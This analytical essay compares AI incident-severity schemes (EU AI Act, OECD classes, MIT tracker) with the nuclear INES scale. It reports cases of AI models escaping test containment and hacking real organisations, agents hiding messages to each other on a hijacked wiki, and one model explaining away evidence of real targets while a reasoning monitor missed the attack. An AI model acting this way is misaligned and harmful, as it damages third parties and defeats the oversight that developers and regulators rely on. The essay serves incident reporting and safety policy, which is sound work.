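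Article 3(49) does not mention cybersecurity breaches, and the Code's glossary gives priority to the Act's definitions wherever the two conflict. A developer could therefore argue that a breach which caused none of the four listed harms is not a serious incident. There is good reason to reject this argument, because it would leave the Code's five-day deadline with almost nothing to apply to.

**Did the AI cause it?** Yes, and directly.

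Public accounts do not settle when OpenAI became aware of the incident. Küsters, drawing on a conference talk by two OpenAI employees, writes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the company's monitoring missed the models' behaviour, which came to light roughly two months later through an unrelated outage. But Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) cites an investigation by outside safety experts, who found that staff had noticed unusual communications during testing in May and let training continue. The five days probably began only when OpenAI connected its models to the intrusion, because noticing strange messages is different from knowing that a model has broken into another company.

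On this reading, OpenAI had to report the breach within five days, unless the Act exempts it as research. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) says that OpenAI told the AI Office about the breach.

### The agents on the German wiki

The other case did far less damage and is harder to classify. In spring 2026, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and wrote roughly 18,000 posts there over two months to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. The company called it misalignment, meaning the agents had behaved in ways it did not intend. It later filed an incident report with the Commission, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

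The agents stole nothing and nobody has demonstrated measurable harm, so the event does not obviously fit any of the categories in Article 3(49). OpenAI might have treated the takeover of somebody else's website as a cybersecurity breach, but it is debatable whether the breach was *serious*. Neither OpenAI nor the Commission has said which duty the report was meant to meet. OpenAI may have filed it as a precaution or in response to bad publicity.

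The event would have been easier to rate on an INES-style scale, where an event that caused no harm can still be rated by how much protection remained. In this case, at least one protection, monitoring, had failed for two months.

If the event was a serious incident, OpenAI may also have missed the deadline for reporting it. Reuters found that OpenAI's leaders knew about the wiki weeks before the company said anything publicly. The Commission's spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, would not say when OpenAI filed its report, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was late. He said that incident reports "are not just a tick-box" and that companies have to be precise about the measures they plan to take.

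### Does the research exemption cover an escape from a test?

Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development from the Act if they take place before a model goes on the market. If this exclusion covers an escape from an internal test, OpenAI had no duty under the Act to report the Hugging Face breach, however severe it was.

Küsters thinks the breach probably falls outside the duty because the evaluation was internal, the model was unreleased, and Article 55(1)(c) applies to companies whose models are on the market. Huxiu finds the same gap in the Act's definitions. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. A provider is a company that places a model on the market, which means making it available in the EU for the first time. Under these definitions, the reporting duty begins at release. Küsters considers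 the gap structural because developers run their most demanding tests of dangerous capabilities before release.

There are several arguments on the other side, and they vary in strength.

Recital 115, part of the Act's preamble, calls for a report if "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". Mentioning development separately from use suggests that lawmakers wanted the duty to report to apply before release. But recitals only help to interpret the Act's articles and cannot override them. Companies also keep developing models after release, so the word "development" would still have some meaning if the duty started only at release.

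The Code is more explicit. Its signatories commit to reporting serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which it says includes development before a model reaches the market. OpenAI has signed the whole Code, according to The Next Web. However, the Code is a voluntary way of complying with the Act, so it probably cannot create a legal duty that the Act excludes.

Another argument for applying the Act is that Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, and a model attacking a real company is operating in those conditions. But the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, which suggests something the developer set out to do, and OpenAI was trying to keep its models contained.

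The best argument is about which models took part. OpenAI contrasts GPT-5.6 Sol with the "pre-release" prototype, which implies that Sol had already been released. OpenAI had weakened Sol's refusals for the test, but the Code treats versions with different safeguards as versions of the same model. If Sol was on the EU market, OpenAI was testing a model already subject to Article 55, and an exemption for work before release does not obviously cover the test. The Next Web reports that OpenAI attributed the breach mainly to the prototype, but that may not matter, because Commitment 9 applies even when a model led to the breach only indirectly.

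Bastians and Herbosch also conclude that the Hugging Face breach was reportable, and warn that future incidents may not be. If the breach was reportable because Sol was involved, that was largely luck. If the prototype had acted alone, the exemption would probably have applied, even though Hugging Face would have suffered the same break-in. A developer could even avoid the reporting duty by running its riskiest tests only on models it has never released.

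Testing before release is a poor reason to exempt an incident from reporting. The Chernobyl accident happened during a test, and nobody would leave it off INES for that reason. Küsters makes a similar comparison with aviation, where independent accident investigators cover test flights as well as certified operations. He wants the Commission to use the Code, guidance on Article 55 or a separate mechanism to clarify how developers should report incidents from tests before release. But if the exemption is as broad as he believes, guidance may not be enough, and lawmakers would have to amend the Act.

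In the meantime, developers have to interpret the exemption themselves. A nuclear operator may underrate an event, but it does not usually decide whether the scale covers that event.

### The Commission's inquiries

The Commission signalled early that it considers events like these its responsibility. Just before its new powers began in August, it listed "loss of control" and "cyber offense" among the systemic risks that the rules cover, Fortune (2026) reported. By early September, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, had confirmed a first round of information requests to selected developers. The requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). The Commission did not name the recipients.

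In October the inquiry became more specific. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, describes requests to OpenAI about Hugging Face and to Anthropic about a model that gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Self-reporting had started the process, but the AI Office sent the requests because it considered the documents that the two companies had volunteered insufficient. Lawyers were meanwhile disputing whether the Act applied to the incidents at all (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026).

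Formal proceedings could open in December or be delayed until January, according to Stanciuc, who cites Bloomberg. The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any organisations based in the EU.

Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks as well as to report serious incidents, so the Commission could act on the breaches without deciding whether OpenAI and Anthropic had to report them. It would still have to address the research exemption, because Article 2(8) limits the whole Act, including the duty to assess risks.

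## How the OECD and researchers sort AI incidents by severity

EU law classifies an event only as a serious incident or not. The OECD divides AI events into five classes, and researchers have built scales with thresholds in deaths and dollars. Developers don't have to use the OECD classes or the researchers' scales, but these are the closest AI equivalents to INES.

### The OECD's five classes

*Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) sets out classes based on whether harm happened and how bad it was or could have been. The OECD had first reviewed more than 30 standards, laws and other frameworks.

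| Class | Did harm happen? | What harm? |
|---|---|---|
| AI hazard | No, but it plausibly could | Any harm on the OECD's list |
| Serious AI hazard | No, but it plausibly could | A death, another serious harm or a disaster |
| AI incident | Yes | Any harm on the list |
| Serious AI incident | Yes | A death or another serious harm |
| AI disaster | Yes | Serious harm that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope |

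The OECD drew on a late draft of the AI Act, so its list closely follows the Act's four kinds of harm. But the list adds harm to communities and breaches of labour and intellectual property rights. The OECD also counts financial losses and damage to an organisation's reputation as harm to property.

The hazard category covers both near misses and mere risks, so an agent that broke through two safeguards before a third stopped it falls in the same class as a flawed design that has never led to misbehavior. INES raters would separate the two by how much protection was left.

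INES also puts near misses and actual harm on one scale, so a bad near miss at Level 3 outranks a small radiation dose at Level 2. The OECD does not rank its hazards against its incidents, so its classes don't show whether an agent nearly shutting down a hospital (a serious hazard) matters more than a chatbot's bad advice costing a customer $200 (an incident).

Perset and Aranda also don't specify when an incident becomes serious. They say this depends heavily on context and that each jurisdiction may define it differently. They add that small incidents can accumulate into a serious one, but don't say how many it takes.

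### A common form for reports

The OECD followed the definitions with a standard set of questions for incident reports. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) draws 88 possible criteria from four existing OECD and outside resources, including a product recall portal, and keeps 29 of them. Ten of these appeared in at least three of the resources, and the other 19 filled gaps.

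Seven criteria are mandatory:

- a title
- a description of the incident
- how the AI system is related to it
- who is submitting the report
- supporting material
- severity
- the type of harm

The other 22 are optional, including the date, the name of the AI system, the company that developed it and the number of people affected. None of the 29 covers which safeguards failed or which held.

The person submitting the report chooses the severity from the five classes or "other". That person may be a user, a victim, or someone who works for the developer, a regulator or a campaign group. The form asks which applies, so readers can tell when a developer has graded its own incident, but the framework includes no step for checking the grade.

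The framework is voluntary, and the OECD cannot oblige a company to file a report. "Mandatory" criteria are only those a report must answer to be complete. Governments may adapt the framework, for example by making more criteria mandatory, and their own reporting laws take precedence. A country could therefore adopt the framework and add a question about failed safeguards.

### What the OECD's monitor can see

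The OECD also rates incidents itself, through its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a process that runs daily and relies on language models:

1. A news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day groups those about the same event and picks out the events that involve AI, about 1,000 a day.
2. A small OpenAI model discards events that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
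3. The models then classify each article separately, and the event takes the most common label. If two of three articles describe a hazard, the event becomes a hazard.
4. Another OpenAI model reads three articles from prominent outlets and fills in the remaining details, including severity.

The OECD's incident monitor gives the public a severity rating that the developer did not choose. But the OECD does not verify the news reports behind the rating, and a near miss that stays inside a company never reaches the monitor. The monitor generates the rating when it first lists an event and adds articles to the event for only four days, so a later investigation may not change the rating. The OECD is developing a way for people to submit reports directly.

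The monitor's classifications can be rough. Its entry on the Hugging Face breach, the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face*, rates the breach an "AI incident" rather than a serious one. The machine-written explanation is that the attack disrupted critical infrastructure, but that is a doubtful description of a platform for sharing AI models. The same entry lists the types of harm as economic and reputational, and omits infrastructure.

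"AI incident" is a defensible classification, since the entry reports no theft of customer data. But it is based on the harm that occurred, so it doesn't help readers assess what the models could have done next. If the OECD was still using the same process in July 2026, an OpenAI model graded an incident that OpenAI's models had caused. There is no sign that this made the rating lenient, but such a rating would be a poor substitute for independent confirmation.

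### Scales with more levels

Most of the graded scales derive from work at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). An early version, described in the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0*, had five levels from negligible to critical, and two people classified each incident. It rated near misses as seriously as actual harm, so an event was "severe" if a small number of people were gravely injured or killed, or almost were. The annotators marked 15 incidents as near misses and 41 as having caused harm, and could not tell for 44. CSET later published a broader framework for describing AI harms, but left severity to future versions.

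The MIT AI Incident Tracker covers 1,600 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public archive that accepts voluntary reports, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*. A language model rates the severity of each incident from negligible to catastrophic for 13 kinds of harm. Ten of these come from CSET's taxonomy, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* lists the three additions as psychological harm, epistemic harm, and child sexual exploitation and abuse.

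*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, used a ten-category version of the scale. MIT FutureTech, a research group, has published its thresholds, which include these:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None, or a contained breach of basic data |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Up to 1,000 people identifiable |
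| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Up to 1 million people identifiable |
| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | More than 1 million people |
| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Total surveillance state, or global loss of privacy |

These numeric levels are easier to check than the word "serious", but the bands are very wide. Under INES, one death from radiation means at least Level 4 and a few tens mean Level 6, while on this scale one death and 99 deaths are both Level 3. The financial column also has a gap, so a loss of $50 billion has no level.

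Comparing different kinds of harm is harder still. If a risk could cause several kinds, the experts in the survey had to rate it by the one with the highest level, as INES raters do. That makes sense only if a Level 3 privacy breach is about as bad as a Level 3 physical harm. Mylius, who built the tracker's original rating tool, does not claim in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (2025) that levels are equivalent across categories. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026), a statistical study of the tracker's data, uses the levels only as a ranking, treating a 4 as worse than a 2 but not as twice as bad.

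The tracker is of little use for studying near misses, because it rates an incident with no reported harm of a given type as negligible for that type, however close the incident came to causing it. It also doesn't capture harms that build up over many events, such as job losses.

### How well the ratings agree

Mylius's original tool used a language model to summarise the reports and list the harms, and then to rate each harm. The second step used only the list, because commentary in the reports had led to errors. Spot-checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's, and some were further off. These differences were more common for harms without numerical thresholds.

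The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a later, more careful test. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently rated ten incidents for ten kinds of harm, using the same reports and instructions as the models. The study measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. This measure counts a disagreement of two levels four times as much as a disagreement of one.

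The two reviewers' agreement on severity was only 0.31, which statisticians conventionally call "fair". They then discussed their differences and settled on a joint rating for each item. The study compared eight language models' ratings with these joint ratings, and several models' ratings matched them at least as closely as the reviewers' original ratings had matched each other.

This is weaker support for the models than it sounds, because 0.31 is a low bar. The models also had an easier target, since discussion had presumably removed some of the reviewers' mistakes. But kappa can be low even when raters mostly agree, if nearly all the ratings are the same. Many of the 100 ratings were probably "negligible", as few incidents cause ten kinds of harm. The test covered only ten incidents, too few to support firm conclusions, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative plans a larger one.

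For self-rating, the disagreement between the reviewers matters more than the models' scores. The two reviewers often chose different levels even though neither had a stake in the result. A developer with a stake could choose the lower of two plausible levels, and an outsider would struggle to prove that choice wrong.

### Scoring an AI near miss the nuclear way

None of these systems grades a near miss by how much protection was left, as INES does. To see whether that could work for AI, suppose a developer is testing an agent that writes and runs software. Three safeguards contain it:

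- a block on its access to the internet
- a second AI model that watches the agent and stops anything suspicious
- a rule that an employee must approve any use of the company's passwords

The agent finds a gap in the block, and the monitoring model does not detect this. The agent then asks for a password, the employee refuses, and nobody is harmed.

This would not be a serious incident under the EU AI Act. The OECD would class it as a hazard or a serious hazard, depending on what could plausibly have followed, and the MIT tracker would rate it negligible for every kind of harm.

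In INES terms, one safety layer is left, so the basic rating is Level 3, 2 or 1, depending on whether the worst possible accident would fall in the high (Levels 5 to 7), middle or low band. Counting the layers is easy in theory, but once that is done, the rating depends entirely on the worst case.

### No agreed worst case

At a nuclear facility, the worst case depends on how much radioactive material is present and how it could escape, so raters can determine that worst case before anything goes wrong.

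The agent has no such inventory. What it could do depends on its skills, the systems it can reach and how long it goes unnoticed. One rater might think it would have copied some test files. A second might imagine the theft of half a million people's records, and a third an attack on hospitals that kills hundreds. If these outcomes correspond roughly to the low, middle and high INES bands, the three raters would put the same event at Level 1, Level 2 and Level 3.

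INES requires raters to consider anything physically possible. If AI raters had to do the same, they might put every worst case for the most capable models in the top band. A coding assistant's near miss would then get the same rating as a near miss by an agent built for hacking.

A regulator or standards body could fix this by assigning a worst-case band in advance to each combination of skill and access. For example, an agent that has failed tests of hacking ability and holds no passwords might go in the low band, and an agent that is skilled at hacking and has a route to the internet might go in the high one. Untested models would go in the high band by default, which would give developers a reason to test them. The bands would be partly arbitrary, but all raters would use the same ones.

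### Safeguards that fail together

Safeguards count as separate layers only if they fail independently. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) shows how much this matters. If ten safeguards each fail one time in ten and are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion times. If they always fail in the same conditions, all ten fail together one time in ten, so having ten gives no more protection than having one.

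Dung and Mai compared seven methods of making models behave safely against seven ways such methods can fail, and tentatively concluded that the methods share many of these failures. Their analysis is theoretical and covers ways of training and designing models, not network blocks or human approval, which probably have less in common. The monitoring model in the example is a more obvious worry. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) warns that similar models share blind spots when they build, defend and test software. It also cites evidence that different models' errors grow more correlated as the models become more capable, so buying the monitor from another company may not be enough.

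This problem does not change the example's rating, because INES gives the same rating whether one layer remains or none. It matters more for events that look mild. Suppose an agent in the high band has four safeguards and one fails, leaving three. The event is then a Level 1. But if the remaining three are all monitors built on the same model, they may amount to a single layer, which would make the event a Level 3. A developer that counted the monitors separately would then underrate the event by two levels, perhaps in good faith.

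Developers could reduce the uncertainty by listing what each safeguard depends on and counting safeguards that share a dependency as one. When a trick defeats one safeguard, they could also have testers try it on all the others. Safeguards that do not rely on a model, such as a physically disconnected network, would be easier to count as separate layers.

### No approved design to measure against

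Every nuclear plant has written operating limits, which specify the equipment that must be working for the plant to keep running. When an inspection finds a backup pump out of order, the event is normally rated Level 0 if the limits allow the reactor to run temporarily without the pump, and at least Level 1 otherwise.

AI developers have no equivalent that a rater could rely on. If the company had switched off the monitoring model that week to save money, a rater could call this a failed safeguard or an ordinary choice about how to run the test. The same question arises in the Hugging Face case, where OpenAI had deliberately weakened its models' refusals. A rater could argue that OpenAI had removed a layer of protection, or that refusals were never part of the protection for that test.

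The obvious fix is for developers to write operating limits before each risky test or release. The limits would state which safeguards must work, what the agent may access and when staff must stop it. A developer could set loose limits or rewrite them after an incident, so an outside body should at least hold a dated copy. Ideally that body would approve the limits, but it would need staff who understand the systems. Developers would also need to write new limits whenever the model or its tools changed substantially, which happens far more often than a redesign at a power plant.

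### Too little data on failures

INES raters have each plant's own estimates of how often faults occur, as well as the rule of thumb that a layer fails about once in a hundred times. A fault likely to happen during the plant's lifetime is "expected", while one likely to happen less than once in 10,000 years is "unlikely".

Nobody has comparable figures for how often an agent tries to leave a test environment, or how often a monitor misses an attempt. A developer could measure a safeguard's failure rate, but would need about 300 trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a hundred. The trials would have to resemble what a model would attempt if it tried persistently to get past the safeguard, and the result might not hold for the next version.

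Records of real failures would help, but Sidhu and colleagues find that no system for tracking AI near misses is widely used. Other fields collect such records by defining what counts as an event whether or not it causes harm. The NRC does this for American nuclear plants. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* gives a life sciences example, in which the US National Institutes of Health counts any escape of an organism from containment as an incident, even if nobody came close to falling ill.

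Developers could adopt the same rule for agents and log every escape from a test environment, including which safeguards failed or held. If they pooled the logs, raters could eventually replace the nuclear rule of thumb with figures for AI. Until then, a developer could publish a range instead of a single level, along with its assumed worst case and its count of the remaining safeguards. In the example, the range would be Levels 1 to 3. The public would learn little from a range that wide, but other experts could see which assumption to dispute.

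## First ratings made on little information, and how they are corrected

After an earthquake and tsunami disabled the Fukushima Daiichi power plant in March 2011, Japan's nuclear regulator raised its rating of the accident from Level 3 to Level 7 within a month. It published a single level each time, though it could have published a range. In 2026, Anthropic also judged break-ins by its own models to be more serious when it reviewed them again.

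### From Level 3 to Level 7 in a month

The plant's three running reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck on the afternoon of 11 March. The tsunami then flooded electrical rooms and seawater pumps, and staff lost every means of cooling the fuel. The regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), issued four ratings:

| Date in 2011 | Level | Main ground |
|---|---|---|
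| 12 March, 12:30 a.m. | 3 | The plant had lost the power it needed for cooling |
| 12 March, night | 4 | Radiation at the site boundary exceeded the legal limit |
| 18 March | 5 | More than a few per cent of the core's radioactive material had probably escaped from the fuel |
| 12 April | 7 | The estimated release to the air was far above the Level 7 threshold |

Kobori reports in *Fukushima crisis initially categorized as 'incident,' not accident* that the Level 3 rating came about ten hours after the earthquake. Less than three hours later, it was announced that radioactive steam would be vented from one of the reactors.

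*Radiation Leak At Fukushima-Daiichi Rated INES Level 4* (Dalton, 2011) noted that NISA's INES report to the IAEA contained no radiation measurements when NISA moved to Level 4. A later version of the report, which survives as the Laka Foundation's *Abnormal rise of radioactive dosage value at site boundary (INES Level 4)*, gives the limit at the boundary as 0.5 millisieverts an hour. NISA was estimating the damage inside the reactors from a dose rate at the site boundary, and it thought a reading of this size pointed to a release from the fuel of less than a few per cent, the threshold for Level 5.

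By 18 March NISA still could not make a detailed estimate, because some instruments had failed and the pressure and water levels had changed in complicated ways. But radiation was high in the suppression chamber, a part of the containment that condenses steam, and the damaged fuel had apparently produced enough hydrogen to wreck a reactor building. Some of this evidence was nearly a week old, since hydrogen had exploded at Unit 1 on 12 March and at Unit 3 on 14 March. On 14 March the French regulator was already arguing for Level 5 or 6, according to Merrifield (2011), in *Was Fukushima Rated Correctly on INES?*.

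The Level 5 rating was also based on an incomplete assessment. In NISA's *INES Ratings on the Events in Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS and Fukushima Dai-ni* (2011), Units 1 to 3 score 5 on barriers and controls and 3 on defence in depth, but the entry for people and the environment is "TBD" (to be determined). NISA still gave an overall rating of 5, in brackets and with a note that it was temporary.

### The release estimate behind Level 7

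To fill in the missing score, NISA needed to know how much radioactive material had reached the air. It worked forwards from an analysis of the reactors' condition. The Nuclear Safety Commission, a separate government panel, worked backwards from iodine and caesium measured in the environment. NISA converted both results into iodine-131 equivalent, multiplying the caesium-137 by 40 as the IAEA's manual requires. The figures are in METI's *INES (the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale) Rating on the Events* (2011), from the industry ministry that NISA belonged to. In terabecquerels (TBq), they are:

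| | NISA's estimate | Commission's estimate | Chernobyl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iodine-131 | 130,000 | 150,000 | 1,800,000 |
| Caesium-137 | 6,100 | 12,000 | 85,000 |
| Caesium-137 × 40 | 244,000 | 480,000 | 3,400,000 |
| Total | 374,000 | 630,000 | 5,200,000 |

The Commission's total is about 1.7 times NISA's, and nearly all of the difference comes from the caesium. The difference did not affect the rating, because Level 7 starts at about 50,000 TBq and even the lower total is more than seven times that. Either estimate of the iodine alone was enough for Level 7.

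Dalton (2011) reported in *Fukushima-Daiichi INES Rating Increased To Level 7* that NISA also stopped rating Units 1, 2 and 3 separately and treated them as one event. The IAEA later recommended the same approach when a single external disaster causes several reactors to release material, though damage that stays inside each reactor is still rated separately. The rating would have reached Level 7 even without combining the reactors. If all of the material came from these three, at least one released a third or more of the total, and a third of NISA's estimate is over 120,000 TBq, which is enough for Level 7.

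The announcement alarmed people who took it to mean that the accident was getting worse. The Atomic Energy Society of Japan responded with AESJ's *Comments on INES level 7 tentative estimation for Fukushima-Daiichi Accident*, which explained that conditions at the plant had not changed and that radiation around it was gradually falling. Only the estimate was new. NISA had tried to prevent the misunderstanding by adding at once that the release was about 10% of Chernobyl's. (On its own figures, the range was 7% to 12%.)

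Merrifield, a former NRC commissioner who had moved to a company in the nuclear industry, thought Japan should have raised the rating a week or two earlier, and that the delay had made people more worried. He also thought Level 7 might be too high, since Chernobyl released about ten times as much radioactive material and Japan had evacuated residents promptly and kept contaminated food off the market. His complaint about timing is fair, but his objection to the level is a criticism of how INES is designed.

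### "At least Level 3"

In an annex to its 2014 guide, the IAEA worked out what NISA could have known in the first days. Cooling had failed, so the event rated Level 3 for defence in depth, the highest level that criterion allows. Nobody knew whether the cores had melted, so the rating for barriers and controls could have been anywhere from 0 to 5. The amount of material that had escaped was also unknown, so the rating for people and the environment could have been anywhere from 0 to 7. The evidence therefore could narrow the overall rating only to between Levels 3 and 7.

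The IAEA suggests that a regulator in this position announce that "the event is at least Level 3" and explain that it is trying to find out how much radioactive material has escaped. Once it was clear that fuel had melted, the regulator could have said "at least Level 5".

This advice follows from the rule that the highest score decides the rating:

final level = highest of the three scores ≥ highest score known so far

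If the known scores are right, adding a missing one can raise the rating but can never lower it. Kenji Sumita, a nuclear engineer at Osaka University, told Kobori that NISA's early assessment was faulty in hindsight. Level 3 was faulty as an estimate of the accident but correct as a minimum. The Level 5 that NISA announced on 18 March, with one score still missing, was also correct as a minimum.

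A minimum rating can also mislead, because "at least Level 3" may sound reassuring when officials have just said that a major event is under way and the emergency plan is in force. In that case, the IAEA advises officials to say that they cannot rate the event yet, and to concentrate on the state of the plant and what residents should do. It also considers a maximum rating useful for minor events, because an early statement that an event is no higher than Level 2 can stop rumours. A maximum is riskier than a minimum, since any score still missing could exceed it.

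In the main text of the guide, however, a provisional rating is supposed to be the rater's best judgement of the final outcome. By that standard, NISA should probably have skipped Level 4, because the annex advises that a widespread failure to cool the fuel usually means melting in most of the core, which makes Level 5 more likely. The IAEA wrote that advice with lessons from Fukushima that NISA did not have. A minimum rating and a best judgement serve different purposes, though, and a regulator could give both, as in "at least Level 3, and probably Level 5 or higher".

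### When a provisional rating should change

The IAEA wants countries to decide in advance when raters may issue a provisional rating. The first report of an event should not wait for that rating. Raters who issue one should say why it is provisional and when to expect an update.

The IAEA warns that changing a provisional rating, whether up or down, damages trust, and that frequent changes suggest nobody understands the situation or has it under control. It therefore advises against revising the rating each time new information arrives. When a revision is necessary, officials should explain whether the accident itself has changed, new information has come in, or experts have refined an earlier estimate. The Atomic Energy Society had to give that explanation for Fukushima.

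Raters who want few changes may be tempted to wait too long, as Merrifield thought NISA had. They can partly avoid this problem by giving a minimum rating. A change from "Level 3" to "Level 5" looks like a correction, but "at least Level 5" is consistent with an earlier rating of "at least Level 3".

The IAEA recommends issuing a final rating only when raters are confident that it will not change, ideally within six months. For a severe accident, that probably means waiting until the emergency is over. Japan's procedure made the six-month target difficult to meet. NISA gave a temporary rating, and a committee of experts settled the official one only after investigators had found the causes and NISA had confirmed measures to prevent a recurrence. Those measures can take years at a wrecked plant, and they don't affect any of the numbers that determine an INES level. In 2018 Japan's Ministry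 of the Environment still described Fukushima as "provisionally evaluated" at Level 7.

INES plays no part in emergency decisions, so a slow or mistaken rating did not have to delay the evacuation. Residents within 20 kilometres had already left when the accident was still officially rated Level 5.

### Anthropic's first judgement

Anthropic was reviewing past tests, not responding to an unfolding emergency. On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, it began searching its own cybersecurity tests for similar incidents. It reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. By the next day it had found three incidents. It notified the affected organisations on 27 July and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July. Nolan (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic says its Claude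 models hacked three real companies during internal testing* that Anthropic was the second major lab to make such a disclosure that month.

In each test, a model had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve hidden information. The prompt said there was no internet access, but the models did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that had built the tests. The models reached the internet and broke into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had been able to reach two of them, and neither had noticed the break-in.

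Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, placing most of the blame on the test setup and less on the models' own tendencies. It argued that models told they were offline could, "arguably reasonably", take real systems for part of the exercise. It also found it somewhat reassuring that the newest of the three models had stopped when it identified its target as real.

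This was a judgement about the cause, and Anthropic gave no severity grade. But the cause affects how serious the incidents were, because closing an internet connection fixes a faulty test, while a fault in the model would be present wherever the model is used.

The July report included evidence against Anthropic's conclusion. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the company it was attacking was real, and continued each time. Claude Mythos 5 wrote that uploading malicious software to a public library that programmers download from would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated, and uploaded the software. Anthropic conceded that this fell short of how it wanted the model to behave.

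### The September reassessment

Anthropic partly revised its position on 31 August, when it wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it no longer believed the incidents were "operational issues alone". It named motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task as possible faults in the models. By then it had another case to consider, because the UK's AI Security Institute had reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute had given the model internet access on purpose, so nobody could blame a connection left open by mistake.

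On 9 September Anthropic called the incidents serious. It concluded that the models had been reckless and had shown biased reasoning, reading the evidence in whatever way let them continue. It also admitted that it should not have made such strong claims in July about what the models believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

Anthropic had greatly widened its search, to roughly 481 million transcripts. An automated scan flagged 9.2 million of these for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed them. This turned up nothing as bad as the three known incidents and a fourth that Anthropic had found in August. Anthropic now took a harsher view because it had studied the original transcripts more closely, not because of anything the wider search found.

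In July, Anthropic had relied mainly on the models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write out as they work. Mythos 5 regularly called the internet a simulation in its chain of thought, and Anthropic took this as a sign that the model believed it. By September it had tested that assumption in several ways:

- **Showing the evidence out of context.** Anthropic gave fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident separately. They judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said so about only 1%.
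- **Interrupting with questions.** Researchers paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether it might be affecting real systems. Soon after it had committed to the attack, it said yes as often as 88% of the time. That later fell to almost zero. It was also about twice as likely to admit possible harm, 27% against 13%, when told that the question was a private note.
- **Editing the evidence.** Researchers made it plainer that the internet was real and reran the model from just before it committed to the attack. It then acknowledged that the target might be real 88% of the time, up from about 11%, but went ahead about as often as before. It gave up the original plan only when told outright that the system was live, and in 22% of those reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

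Anthropic also used tools that try to read a model's internal state, which gave weak evidence that the model was sometimes less sure than it sounded.

All of these methods have flaws. The phrasing of a question changed the answers, edited transcripts differ from the original situation, and Anthropic relied on other language models to classify most of the results. The comparisons between conditions are more reliable than any single percentage. The tests undermine the July explanation that a false belief accounted for most of the behaviour, because changing what the model said about its surroundings barely changed its actions. They do not prove that Mythos 5 knew it was attacking real systems, and Anthropic found no sign that the model was aware of being misleading.

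The reassessment also changed which incident looked worst:

| Model | Anthropic's view in July | Anthropic's view in September |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Had the most serious impact, and was the only one to continue after recognising a real target | Reckless, but far less likely to attack when given clues that nobody had authorised it |
| Mythos 5 | Guessed that the internet was real, then convinced itself otherwise | The most worrying of the three, because it explained away strong evidence |
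| Research model | Stopped by itself, which was the behaviour Anthropic most wanted | May have stopped by luck, since it continued the attack in most reruns |

In July, Anthropic had tentatively suggested that more advanced models might respond better. After the reassessment, these three incidents no longer supported that idea. However, when Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 test, two newer models took harmful actions less often, roughly 30% of the time compared with 80%.

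Anthropic kept some of its reassuring claims, saying that the models had stuck to their assigned tasks, had not hidden their actions or worked with other agents, and had not shown a new kind of misalignment. It thought such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. It had also signed an agreement with METR, an independent evaluator, to investigate.

Anthropic ran the old transcripts through a new monitor that reads models' chains of thought for signs of reckless behaviour. The monitor missed the Mythos 5 attack because it relied on the model's reasoning that the systems were simulated and nobody could be harmed. Anthropic's staff had given the same account too much weight in July. A rater, human or model, who starts with the explanation of the model involved in an incident may well end up agreeing with it.

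### Minimal impact, unacceptable delay

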